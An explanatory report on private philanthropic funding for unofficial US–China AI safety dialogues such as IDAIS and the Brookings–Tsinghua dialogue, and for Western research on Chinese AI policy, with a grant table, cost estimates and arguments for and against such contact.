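# Philanthropic support for US–China AI safety dialogues and research on Chinese AI policy

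## What unofficial US–China dialogue on AI is, and who takes part

Unofficial US–China dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI) consists of private meetings, usually a few days long, at which Chinese and American experts discuss the dangers of AI and what their countries might do about them. Participants include computer scientists, retired generals, former diplomats, think-tank researchers and occasionally someone from an AI company. None of them can commit a government to anything. Since the late 2010s, a handful of private donors have paid for some of these meetings. Private donors have also supported organisations in China that work on AI safety, and Western researchers who study how China governs AI.

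### The tracks

Diplomats classify talks between countries by who takes part. Track I talks are between governments, and Track II talks are among private experts only. Track 1.5 talks mix private experts with serving officials, who attend in an unofficial capacity, according to *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy* from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), which Congress set up to help prevent and end conflicts. Joseph Montville, a State Department employee, coined the terms Track I and Track II in 1981.

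The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit that hosts Track 1.5 meetings, gives a US–China example. From 2004 to 2019, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and later the Pacific Forum ran a dialogue on nuclear weapons that brought together active and retired government and military officials and think-tank experts. Officials who attend such meetings can take the arguments they hear directly back to their ministries. But leaving officials out can also help. Jennifer Staats of USIP points out that private experts usually know their government's position but don't have to defend it, so they can talk more openly and may get past an impasse that officials would not.

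People use the labels loosely. DefenseScoop (2024), a news site on military technology, quoted a senior official describing a Track II discussion of acceptable error rates. A Chinese participant proposed a "75% safety level" and asked whether the remainder meant one dead American. He may have been joking. The senior official called him "a Chinese official", although Track II dialogues by definition include no officials. Many of the private experts on the Chinese side also work at state universities or state research institutes, so they can speak in an unofficial capacity without being independent of the state.

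In *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, R. David Edelman gave two reasons why a government would tolerate private citizens discussing its security policy with a rival. Edelman is a former US official who has spent years in one of these dialogues. His first reason was deniability, since private experts can explore where two policies might overlap and leave the governments free to adopt some of it or walk away. His second was that people in office don't have time to sit through a 100-hour dialogue or write a 50-page study of every question, so they rely on outsiders who do. Edelman did not claim that Track II offers special access, only that it may produce better ideas. Both he and the host, Ryan Hass, take part in the dialogue they were describing and could be expected to think well of it, though Hass mentioned hearing scepticism about Track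 II both inside government and since leaving it.

Private channels may also stay open when official ones between Washington and Beijing close, which happens often. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026, recalled that China suspended military, law-enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. During the spy-balloon incident of 2023, the US defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a line meant for such crises, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

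These dialogues help little if the experts keep what they learn to themselves. USIP uses the term "transfer" for bringing ideas from private talks into official channels through confidential briefings, memos, speeches or articles. Its experts think private talks work best when they have some connection to the formal policy process.

### An earlier example: Pugwash

The usual precedent is the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957, when scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Cyrus Eaton, a businessman born locally, financed the first conference, according to *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, a page on the Nobel Prize website. The Independent reported that the meetings were typically held outside capital cities and without press, and were followed by a statement "both bland and worthy" and confidential reports that went to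 presidents. A longer history on the Nobel site, also titled *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, credits the meetings with "useful background roles" in preparing the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and several later agreements. Even this modest claim is hard to check, because we can't observe what would have happened without the meetings. The organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995 with Joseph Rotblat, one of its founders.

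### What "AI safety" means, and why China matters to it

AI safety here means preventing severe harm from advanced AI. People might cause that harm, for instance if a terrorist group used a model to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. It could also come from loss of human control, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend and they can no longer correct or stop it. Researchers call a system with such aims "misaligned". The field has some international standing. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio (2026) chaired, had an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China.

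The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and the two governments do not always mean the same thing by either term. When President Xi Jinping called for "secure and controllable" AI in July 2026, he could have been referring to protecting users or, as Kimmel warns, to protecting China's technology from foreigners. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), written after the World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that Chinese regulators focused mainly on information security and keeping AI output within state content rules. It judged that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to make much progress with them, and that proposals about criminals and terrorists had better prospects. Chinese experts do discuss loss of control, however. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarised a report by a major state-affiliated think tank, which considered the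 risk real but unlikely in the near term and therefore gave it medium-to-low priority.

The US and China even use different names for the technology. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two governments had agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses the Trump administration's preferred term. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, announced the same agreement in *Urgent* (2026) as a dialogue on artificial intelligence.

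China matters to AI safety mainly because companies there, such as Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, train large models. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by some months. Several of these companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, so anyone can download and run the models. If only American laboratories adopted a precaution, much of the risk would therefore remain, because Chinese models would reach the same level fairly soon after American ones.

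Many Chinese government bodies also have a role in AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists the internet regulator, the state planning commission, the armed forces, and the ministries for industry, science, foreign affairs, state security and public security. It counts at least nine American agencies and offices, none of them clearly in charge of evaluating models or of diplomacy about them. An outsider who wants to know China's position on AI risk, or whom to invite to a meeting about it, first has to find out which Chinese bodies matter on which questions. The need for that knowledge is a fair part of the case for funding research on the subject.

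### Who sits at the table

The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing is probably the longest-running of the AI dialogues whose dates are public. It began in October 2019, according to *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use* (Xu, 2025), a report in the state-owned newspaper China Daily. The dialogue covers AI in national security, and its American members are mostly people like Edelman and Hass, who have worked in government and might do so again. Their main Chinese counterpart is Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. Concordia AI counted Xiao among the Chinese experts whose views are not government policy but help shape the debate in China.

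Other dialogues treat AI as one subject among several. In October 2025 the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a New York nonprofit, and the China-U.S. Green Fund held the eighth round of a Track II series on the digital economy. Former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and industry met in Beijing for four days. The resulting *Consensus Agreement* (2025) lists semiconductors, AI and mobile networks as topics. Some dialogues also include retired military officers. DefenseScoop reported that Jack Shanahan, who had just left the US Defense Department, joined a Track II dialogue around 2020, when its members were working on shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct.

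The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, complained that most participants in AI dialogues were foreign-policy and military people, with few technical experts or companies. It worried that such groups would treat every issue as geopolitical. AI safety donors care most about meetings with a different mix of participants. *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), focuses on events about catastrophic risk from misaligned AI. These events include participants from at least the United States and China, most with a technical background, and no government representatives.

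Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, has counted 12 Track II dialogues between China and the West, according to Kimmel. A count in May 2024 found eight dialogues since 2022, including Track 1.5 meetings, so the number has grown, though the two counts do not measure quite the same thing.

Participants in unofficial dialogues also seem more hopeful than people who have negotiated with China professionally. Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six participants in Track II or AI safety work to rate twelve possible topics for government talks. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable. The former officials thought meaningful progress was more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair weaknesses in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic on nearly every topic. The sample of thirteen, which included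 many of Kimmel's professional contacts, is weak evidence for a general claim, but the difference is in the direction one would expect.

### What donors pay for

Two sources of funding come up repeatedly. Open Philanthropy is a US grantmaker that mainly advises Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, so its earlier grants carry the old name. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, gives largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant process he mainly funds.

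Scientist dialogues are the most visible work that donors support. The best known is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that began in 2023, where senior Chinese and Western scientists agree on public statements about extreme AI risks. The Safe AI Forum (SAIF), a US nonprofit founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, runs the series. SAIF began inside FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, under fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity receives and manages money for a project without its own charity status. It began to separate from FAR.AI in the second half of 2024.

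Organisations inside China are harder for a foreign donor to support. The main one covered here is Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing. Its founder and chief executive, Brian Tse, is a former investment banker at J.P. Morgan. He is also an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, according to SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025), a contributor page from a Singapore conference on AI. Concordia AI does much more than attend dialogues. Its English-language newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced a 2026 edition of the organisation's survey of Chinese safety work and a new version of a platform that monitors the risks of leading models. Concordia AI also runs a forum at the World AI Conference, which has become a hub for policy dialogues and side events, as its *Special Edition* (2025) notes.

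The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions formed in February 2025, serves as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes and gives foreigners a partner to talk to. Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that Beijing backed it mainly to take part in global discussions, while the leadership's immediate priority remained economic growth through AI.

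Western research on Chinese AI policy means translation, reporting and analysis for readers who cannot follow the Chinese debate directly. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which opened in 2019 with funding from Open Philanthropy, translates and analyses Chinese documents. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began at Oxford, hosted Kimmel's research. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translates Chinese writing on AI in his newsletter, ChinAI. His *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, for example, picks out the main points of a Chinese report on governance. Scott Singer, who co-directs the China AI Initiative at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, also convenes Track II meetings, according to the author note in Singer and Munga (2026).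 Research and dialogue overlap a good deal, because someone who knows which Chinese experts have influence is also well placed to invite them.

Organizations do not always publicly name their private funders. Brookings, for example, thanks "a diverse array of funders" at the end of the published transcript of its Geneva podcast but names none of them.

### Timeline

- 2018: Ding, then a researcher at Oxford, publishes the report *Deciphering China's AI Dream* and starts ChinAI.
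- October 2019: Brookings and Tsinghua begin their dialogue on AI and security.
- October 2023: The first IDAIS meeting takes place at Ditchley Park in England.
- May 2024: US and Chinese officials hold their first government talks on AI, in Geneva, following an agreement between their presidents in November 2023, according to Fudan University.
- November 2025: Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.
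- May 2026: Presidents Trump and Xi agree in Beijing that their governments will hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).
- September 2026: Officials hold a first AI dialogue within their trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports; at a Washington summit the two governments then agree on a further round in November and, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), on a channel for AI-related incidents.
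- November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and agree that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

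## Who has paid, for what, and how much

Published grant amounts for US–China AI dialogues and research on Chinese AI policy total about $5.7 million, excluding one very large grant to Georgetown University. Roughly $2.4 million of that went to dialogues and the rest to research. The true total must be higher, since some funders have named a recipient without giving an amount and others may have published nothing.

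### Dialogues

IDAIS is the dialogue with the best-documented funding. Three funders have published grants to SAIF, the nonprofit that runs the series. The largest, Open Philanthropy, recommended two grants totalling $1,167,513 to support SAIF's "work on AI policy", a description that mentions neither China nor IDAIS.

Jaan Tallinn gave IDAIS $500,000 in 2024, according to the grant list on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* page. The committee does not take applications, so IDAIS did not have to compete for this money in the fund's open round. Tallinn and two advisers discuss ideas with two to five anonymous voters, and the committee then approaches the groups it wants to support.

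The third funder, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, is a large family foundation with no particular history in AI safety. Its page for SAIF, filed under the legal name *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, lists twelve-month grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. The first grant came from a budget for special initiatives and the second from a programme on democracy, rights and governance. SAIF still got nearly four-fifths of its publicly known money from Open Philanthropy and Tallinn, so it would be in financial trouble if either stopped funding it.

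*Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (Hass and Kahl, 2024) names the Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank, and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy, as funders of the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua, but gives no amounts. *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a 2026 China Focus article, also names both, but may have taken the names from Brookings. Brookings did not name its funders in the 2026 podcast about the dialogue, and it is unclear whether the two foundations were still funding it by then.

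The Ford Foundation may have been a third source of money for some of those talks, but the evidence is thin. In September 2019 it approved $270,000 for Track II dialogues organised by the foreign policy programme at Brookings. The grant period began in October 2019, the same month as the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI. But Ford's stated purpose was to rethink the US–China relationship in general, and it did not mention AI.

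In 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, chose to fund a US–China–EU dialogue on the safety of military AI. The grant was part of *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*, a programme mainly for public campaigning. FLI expected to give each project between $100,000 and $500,000, with only the first year's money paid at the start, but its programme page has no figure for this one. Granted AI, a website that collects funding opportunities, lists the recipient as an organisation called INHR.

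### Research

The largest grant by far went to CSET, the Georgetown centre that translates and analyses Chinese documents. In January 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to found it. CSET studies emerging technology and security, and China is only one of its subjects. No published breakdown shows how much of the grant went to work on Chinese AI policy, so it is best to report the grant on its own line rather than count all of it or leave it out.

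Open Philanthropy had started with much smaller grants. It gave $299,320 to Yale in 2017 and £323,646 (about $430,000) to Oxford in 2018 for research on the global politics of AI led by Allan Dafoe, the political scientist who founded GovAI. An even earlier grant to Brookings had little to do with AI. According to the grant notice copied in Longterm Wiki's *Brookings Institution* entry, Good Ventures gave $100,000 over two years for work on China and India because it wanted to learn how policy research works in both countries. It also arranged private briefings with Brookings scholars and expected to keep much of what it learned there to itself.

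Open Philanthropy has twice supported a project at the Carnegie Endowment led by Matt Sheehan, who studies how China regulates AI. It recommended the first grant, $597,717 over two years, in March 2022. Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* entry lists a second grant of $443,732 over two years in April 2025, for research on international AI governance and on the companies that build the most advanced models. Carnegie won the second grant through an open request for proposals, about a year after the first would have run out.

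The Oxford China Policy Lab, a group of researchers at Oxford University who want to reduce the global risks of US–China competition, especially those from AI, has received increasingly large grants. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of Oxford China Policy Lab* records $10,000 from Tallinn in 2022. FLI then gave $252,000 for general support, according to Future of Life Institute's *Oxford China Policy Lab* (2023). The fund's own announcement, Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), lists $719,000 from Tallinn in 2025.

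Of the $719,000, $480,000 was firm and $239,000 was a matching pledge, under which Tallinn would add a dollar for every dollar the lab raised elsewhere by 30 September 2026. SFF had already awarded $100,000 of the recommendation as a "speculation grant", which it makes before its evaluators finish and deducts from the final sum. The lab was one of a handful of applicants to get something from all three of SFF's panels and from the average SFF computes across them. Such broad support is unusual because SFF designed its process to favour projects that excite at least one evaluator.

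In November 2024, the Ford Foundation approved $485,000 for Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation to encourage better-informed policy on the global implications of advanced technology in China. The Future of Life Institute launched a PhD fellowship in US–China AI governance the same year.

### The grants by date

| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
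| Undated, before Open Philanthropy had its own website | Good Ventures, per Longterm Wiki | Brookings | $100,000 | Work on China and India |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | Yale | $299,320 | Global politics of AI |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | Oxford | £323,646 | Global politics of AI |
| January 2019 | Open Philanthropy | Georgetown (CSET) | $55 million | Founding the centre |
| September 2019 | Ford Foundation | Brookings | $270,000 | Track II on US–China relations |
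| From 2019, end unknown | Berggruen and Minderoo, per Hass and Kahl | Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue | Not published | AI in national security |
| March 2022 | Open Philanthropy | Carnegie (Sheehan) | $597,717 | International AI governance |
| 2022 | Tallinn, per Longterm Wiki | Oxford China Policy Lab | $10,000 | General support |
| 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Oxford China Policy Lab | $252,000 | General support |
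| 2023 | Tallinn through SFF | Oxford China Policy Lab | $13,645 | General support |
| 2024 | Tallinn, per Survival and Flourishing Fund | SAIF | $500,000 | General support of IDAIS |
| November 2024 | Ford Foundation | Stanford | $485,000 | Policy on advanced technology in China |
| Undated, by mid-2025 | Open Philanthropy | SAIF | $1,167,513 (two grants) | "Work on AI policy" |
| April 2025 | Good Ventures | Carnegie (Sheehan) | $443,732 | AI governance and frontier companies |
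| 2025 | Future of Life Institute | INHR, per Granted AI | Not published | US–China–EU dialogue on military AI |
| 2025 | Tallinn, per Survival and Flourishing Fund | Oxford China Policy Lab | $719,000 ($239,000 conditional) | General support |
| 2025 | Packard Foundation | SAIF | $300,000 | IDAIS |
| 2026 | Packard Foundation | SAIF | $150,000 | Core support for IDAIS |

### What one IDAIS meeting cost

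The five published awards to SAIF total $2,117,513. IDAIS met four times from 2023 to 2025, which works out to roughly $530,000 a meeting, though the actual figure could be higher or lower.

The average may be too high because the grants also pay SAIF's staff between meetings and support other projects. In *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), FAR.AI said that SAIF would expand into new initiatives. Some of the money is also for later meetings. Excluding Packard's 2026 grant lowers the average to about $490,000. China Focus counts five IDAIS sessions, which suggests a further meeting after 2025, and dividing the full sum by five gives about $420,000. Counting only the grants that mention IDAIS by name gives $950,000, or $190,000 for each of five meetings, but that is surely too low, because SAIF probably used some of Open Philanthropy's money for IDAIS, its best-known activity.

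The figure may also be too low, mainly because general donations to FAR.AI could have paid for early IDAIS work. SAIF operated inside FAR.AI from 2023 and completed its separation only in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists $2,028,000 for FAR.AI. For the second half of that year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) listed another $876,577, including money from Lightspeed Grants, a separate process to which Tallinn was the largest contributor. Future of Life Institute's *2023 Grants* also includes general support for FAR.AI. If a tenth of the $2.9 million from the two SFF announcements went to IDAIS, it would add about $73,000 to the cost of each of the four meetings. The tenth is only an illustration, since FAR.AI mainly does technical research and none of the three records gives SAIF's share.

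It is unclear who paid for the first meeting, in October 2023. No published grant naming SAIF or IDAIS is dated before 2024. Open Philanthropy's two undated awards might have covered the meeting, or FAR.AI or an undisclosed donor might have paid. Hosts may also have lent rooms and staff, which would not appear in grant databases.

On this evidence, each meeting seems to cost a few hundred thousand dollars, including the cost of running SAIF. Adding one more meeting would cost less, because SAIF has to pay most of its staff anyway. To work out how much less, a funder would need a SAIF budget that separates travel and venue costs from salaries.

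### A small part of larger budgets

Open Philanthropy has made hundreds of millions of dollars in AI grants since 2015. Even if the total were only $200 million, SAIF's two grants would make up less than 0.6% of it. Adding the Yale, Oxford and Carnegie grants brings the sum to about $2.9 million, or under 1.5%. The share is much larger if CSET is included, because its founding grant alone was 47 times what SAIF received. Open Philanthropy has therefore given far more to an American centre that studies China, among other things, than to meetings with Chinese scientists.

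The proportions at SFF are similar. SFF recommended $34.33 million in its 2025 round, about 2% of it for the Oxford China Policy Lab. The Initiative Committee's listed grants for 2024 total about $16.6 million, of which IDAIS got 3%. The same committee gave $4 million to Mila, Yoshua Bengio's research institute in Montreal, for a project on safe AI.

These shares leave out China work done by organisations with broader missions. In 2025 SFF also recommended $756,000 for GovAI, which hosted Kimmel's survey of former officials, and $572,000 for IAPS, which wrote the guide for organisers of dialogues. Both sums were for general support, so each organisation could decide how much to spend on China. Nearly all of GovAI's award, $696,000, was a matching pledge. Tallinn would add 25 cents for each dollar GovAI raised elsewhere, so it had to raise almost $2.8 million to collect the full pledge.

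### Reading the grant records

Searching funders' databases for "China" misses much of this funding, because the stated purposes of the SAIF, Carnegie, Yale and Oxford grants do not contain the word. A search does find the two Ford grants, which went to Brookings and Stanford. Ford lists China as a "benefiting location" for both, but that label describes whom the work is meant to help and is not evidence that money went to China.

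Fiscal sponsors make recipients hard to trace because the charity that receives the money is not the organisation that does the work. The Oxford China Policy Lab receives its SFF money through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a California nonprofit that supports university research groups, and SFF paid IAPS through the think tank Rethink Priorities.

The same grant can also appear twice. FLI took part in SFF's funding round in the second half of 2023, so its $252,000 for the Oxford China Policy Lab is in both organisations' records. SFF's table also lists $1,000 from Tallinn and, in brackets, an early speculation grant of $13,645 that replaced the $1,000. Adding up every figure for the lab in both records gives $518,645, almost double the correct total of $265,645. SFF's figures are recommendations, and it warns that some may never become grants.

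Published records probably understate funding in recent years, because funders publish late. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists general support for an association of AI safety and ethics experts in its *2025 Grants*. FLI published the entry with the amount, $1.95 million, on 17 July 2026 as *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026). No grant in the 2025 list has a stated purpose related to China. SFF planned to announce its 2026 recommendations only in the autumn, according to Granted AI.

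Coefficient Giving usually publishes a grant within a few months, but it sometimes waits for the recipient to announce it first. In mid-2025 it stopped writing summary pages for most grants, so its newer records contain less explanation. *Our Process for Publishing Grants* says that the funder's databases contain the "vast majority" of its grants. The rare omissions include grants whose publication could endanger recipients or make their work much less effective, especially in "sensitive political or legal environments". US–China work on AI fits that description well, so omissions may be more common in this field than across Coefficient Giving's grants as a whole, though outsiders cannot check this.

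Other funders' public records also have gaps. The Long-Term Future Fund makes many small grants for work on AI and other long-term risks. Its *April 2023* report (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers 327 grantees over sixteen months, 52 of whom asked not to be reported publicly. They received $1.41 million, about 11% of the money. Nothing connects them to China, but their numbers show that such requests are fairly common.

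Grants from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, are even harder to trace. Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, an overview of the field's donors. Its *Emerging Challenges Fund*, which was open to any donor, had granted only a little over $3.5 million since August 2022 and was closing in 2026. No Longview grant for US–China AI work has come to light, but this is weak evidence that it made none, because so much of its giving is outside the public fund.

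None of the grants in the table went to a mainland Chinese organisation, and no such organisation is named in SFF's 2025 round or among the Initiative Committee's grants. The 2023 list is less conclusive, because many of its smaller entries give only a surname and a topic, with the receiving charity still to be announced. SFF's 2026 rules would make a grant to a mainland Chinese organisation unlikely. According to Granted AI's summary, the round is open to organisations worldwide except those in "adversarial nations", which presumably include China. Western money could still reach people in China through unlisted grants or payments to individuals, so the public record is not enough to determine whether Concordia AI or any other Chinese group has had foreign philanthropic support.

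## Deciding whether to fund contact with China

A donor who wants to reduce the risks of advanced AI can pay for meetings with Chinese experts, pay people to study China from outside, or spend the money at home. The fullest public argument for the meetings comes from Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving and funds such meetings itself. In *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, Christian Ruhl, who leads the organisation's work on global catastrophic risks, complained that people who praise dialogue for "building trust" seldom explain how a meeting changes what a state does. He set out several ways it might, but did not claim to have proved that dialogues work.

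### The case for contact

Hass and Edelman, who take part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, argue that private experts can work on a problem before either government has a position to defend. According to Founders Pledge, officials can also ask a private participant to suggest an idea, so that neither government loses face if the other side dislikes it. Experts can also solve technical problems that hold up official talks. During nuclear test ban negotiations, the Americans wanted inspectors on the ground to tell secret tests from earthquakes, and the Soviets objected. Pugwash participants proposed "black box" seismic detectors. The eventual treaty did not use them, but President Kennedy's science adviser and the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission credited Pugwash with a breakthrough.

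AI dialogues have had no success like that yet. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had been running for more than four years when officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but the official meeting still went badly, and Hass called it "shambolic" in the Brookings podcast. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer 2026) reports that the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign-policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. Private experts who knew both sides were well placed to foresee this, so either they missed it or their governments did not listen.

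Contact might also correct each side's mistakes about the other's fears and capabilities. Founders Pledge's *How philanthropists can help slow the race to dangerous AI* presents this as a security dilemma, in which one country's precautions look like aggression to another. Two governments that would both prefer to go slowly on AI may race anyway if each thinks the other is racing. Something similar may have happened with biological weapons. The United States renounced them under President Nixon but continued defensive research. Ken Alibek, a defector from the Soviet programme, wrote that Soviet officials took this research as a sign of a hidden weapons effort. The Soviet Union went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history. Ruhl speculates that more exchange between experts might have prevented this.

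Participants in AI dialogues do hear things that surprise them. In *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, Kulacki (2025) described a meeting in Tokyo that his employer, the Union of Concerned Scientists, co-hosted. At the meeting, an AI expert from a leading Chinese university gave an account very different from the American story of a desperate race to superintelligence. One professor's view is weak evidence about the Chinese government's intentions.

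Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, argues that dialogue is in America's own interest. Chu said that talking helps the United States see where China is going with AI and understand China's vulnerabilities, and even how to exploit them (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chu was speaking about talks with Chinese officials, but the argument also applies to private meetings, and it gives Beijing the same reason to talk.

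Knowing more about a rival may make a race more dangerous. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) cites two mathematical models with different results. In the older one, a race becomes more dangerous when the competitors know more about each other's progress. In the newer one, this happens only if a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. A laboratory that learns its rival is close behind may well hurry, but if it had been overestimating the rival, the same knowledge could let it slow down.

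Personal ties may matter most in a crisis. In 2020, parts of the Chinese military apparently believed that the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea. A former US policymaker, then at the Defense Department, told Founders Pledge that Chinese officials signalled this fear through unofficial dialogues with American institutions. The warning reached the department's leaders, who called their Chinese counterparts to say that no attack was coming. Others have reported a call by General Mark Milley, but the account of the dialogues' role comes from one unnamed source.

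Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) apply the same thinking to AI in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. They work at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit that received a pilot grant for US–China dialogues from Founders Pledge in 2025. The two governments have since begun to build their own channel. Their dialogue in Shenzhen was to cover testing methods and create a direct alert line for serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A working line would replace some of what private contacts offer. But Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that mistrust remains an obstacle. During the balloon incident of 2023, the Chinese military did not take the American call. It therefore seems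 worth having a few people on each side who know whom to call.

The remaining argument is that meetings spread concern about severe risks among people who advise the Chinese government. IAPS says that international networks of experts seem to have helped with nuclear arms control and could do the same for AI. Founders Pledge considers this the strongest of the seven mechanisms it lists. A foreign donor usually cannot pay for policy advocacy in China, but it can pay for a meeting where influential Chinese scientists and former officials hear the arguments for concern. Meetings may also prompt new research, because if one side keeps bringing long reports on AI misuse, the other may be embarrassed to have none of its own.

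The political scientist Matthew Evangelista found that centralisation sometimes helped such influence succeed in the Soviet Union, because a general secretary who accepted an idea could overrule the institutions opposed to it. China also has a general secretary and a Politburo, though Ruhl calls it a major uncertainty how far the comparison holds.

Tse, who now runs Concordia AI, made a related argument in a talk around 2019. He said that coordination depends on common knowledge, meaning each side has to know that the other also sees the danger of a race in which everyone neglects safety. He also thought that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Stephen Hawking's warnings had influenced Chinese thinkers. If so, ideas about AI risk can reach China without funded meetings. Chinese concern has grown since then. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and according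 to Singer, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American company Anthropic, said its results resembled his company's. Another meeting to alert Chinese experts to these risks is less useful if many of them are already worried.

Many organisers and funders also cite psychological research showing that contact between groups reduces prejudice. A 2006 meta-analysis found a modest negative correlation between contact and prejudice, averaging −0.215. Founders Pledge declines to rely on this research. Much of the original work looked at racial prejudice in settings such as shared student rooms, and governments may have real conflicts of interest that friendliness doesn't remove.

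### The case against

Sceptics say these meetings are just talk because the participants cannot commit their governments to anything. Edelman agrees that they can't ("we are not the government") but thinks outsiders can still supply useful ideas. Those ideas only help if they reach someone in government, so Founders Pledge advises against funding dialogues with no connection to policymaking. It also cites a study by Tobias Böhmelt, which found that official mediation of conflicts worked better than unofficial mediation, but that the two together were about 1.2 times as effective as official mediation alone. Ruhl considers this weak evidence because the conflicts that attract both kinds of mediator may differ from the rest.

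A funder can investigate whether ideas reach policymakers by asking former officials which briefings they received and what they did with them. American officials are much more likely to answer than Chinese officials, so the evidence will probably come mostly from the American side.

Other critics worry about what Beijing gains. Guest and Williams note a complaint among US policymakers that Washington has to make concessions just to get China to talk. These critics can argue that even a private meeting makes China look like a responsible partner, and that Chinese participants can use a shared worry about AI to argue for weaker export controls or slower American development. Their suspicion has a precedent in the Cold War, when Soviet and East German intelligence funded Western peace movements and placed agents in them, and one Reagan administration official called Pugwash's leaders "an unwitting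 tool of the Kremlin, if not worse".

Supporters of contact cannot easily dismiss this argument, because meetings that can spread concern about AI to Beijing can also spread Beijing's preferred policies to Washington. The exchange may be uneven too, since, as IAPS observes, the Chinese government probably has more sway over its universities and companies than the US government has over American ones.

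The best reply is that private participants have no concessions to give, and that people can favour talks while refusing to make concessions for them. Singer, for example, wants the two governments to discuss extreme risks but rejects any "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would ease export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Organisers can make manipulation harder by briefing participants beforehand and questioning them afterwards about claims that may be false. They can also invite people from third countries and more American conservatives, since some dialogues seem to lean slightly liberal.

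Evidence could settle part of this dispute. A researcher could compare what American participants said about export controls before and after they joined a dialogue. People who agree on the facts may still disagree about how much it matters that a meeting flatters Beijing, because that is a political judgement.

Contact also risks leaking useful technical knowledge. Guest and Williams distinguish between spreading know-how and revealing how capable a country's AI systems are. Spreading know-how is hard to avoid altogether, because some safety methods also make models more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. This makes the model easier to steer, which is good for safety, but it also makes the model a better product or weapon.

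Guest and Williams answer the objection by recommending that participants choose topics carefully. They think it is safe to discuss how to assess a model's risks before release, how outside auditors should examine it, and which red lines no system should cross. They also consider some technical subjects fairly safe, such as detecting unusual and possibly hazardous behaviour in a system. Singer similarly suggests that in official talks the two sides could compare how they organise red teams (groups that try to make a model misbehave) but should not explain how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data.

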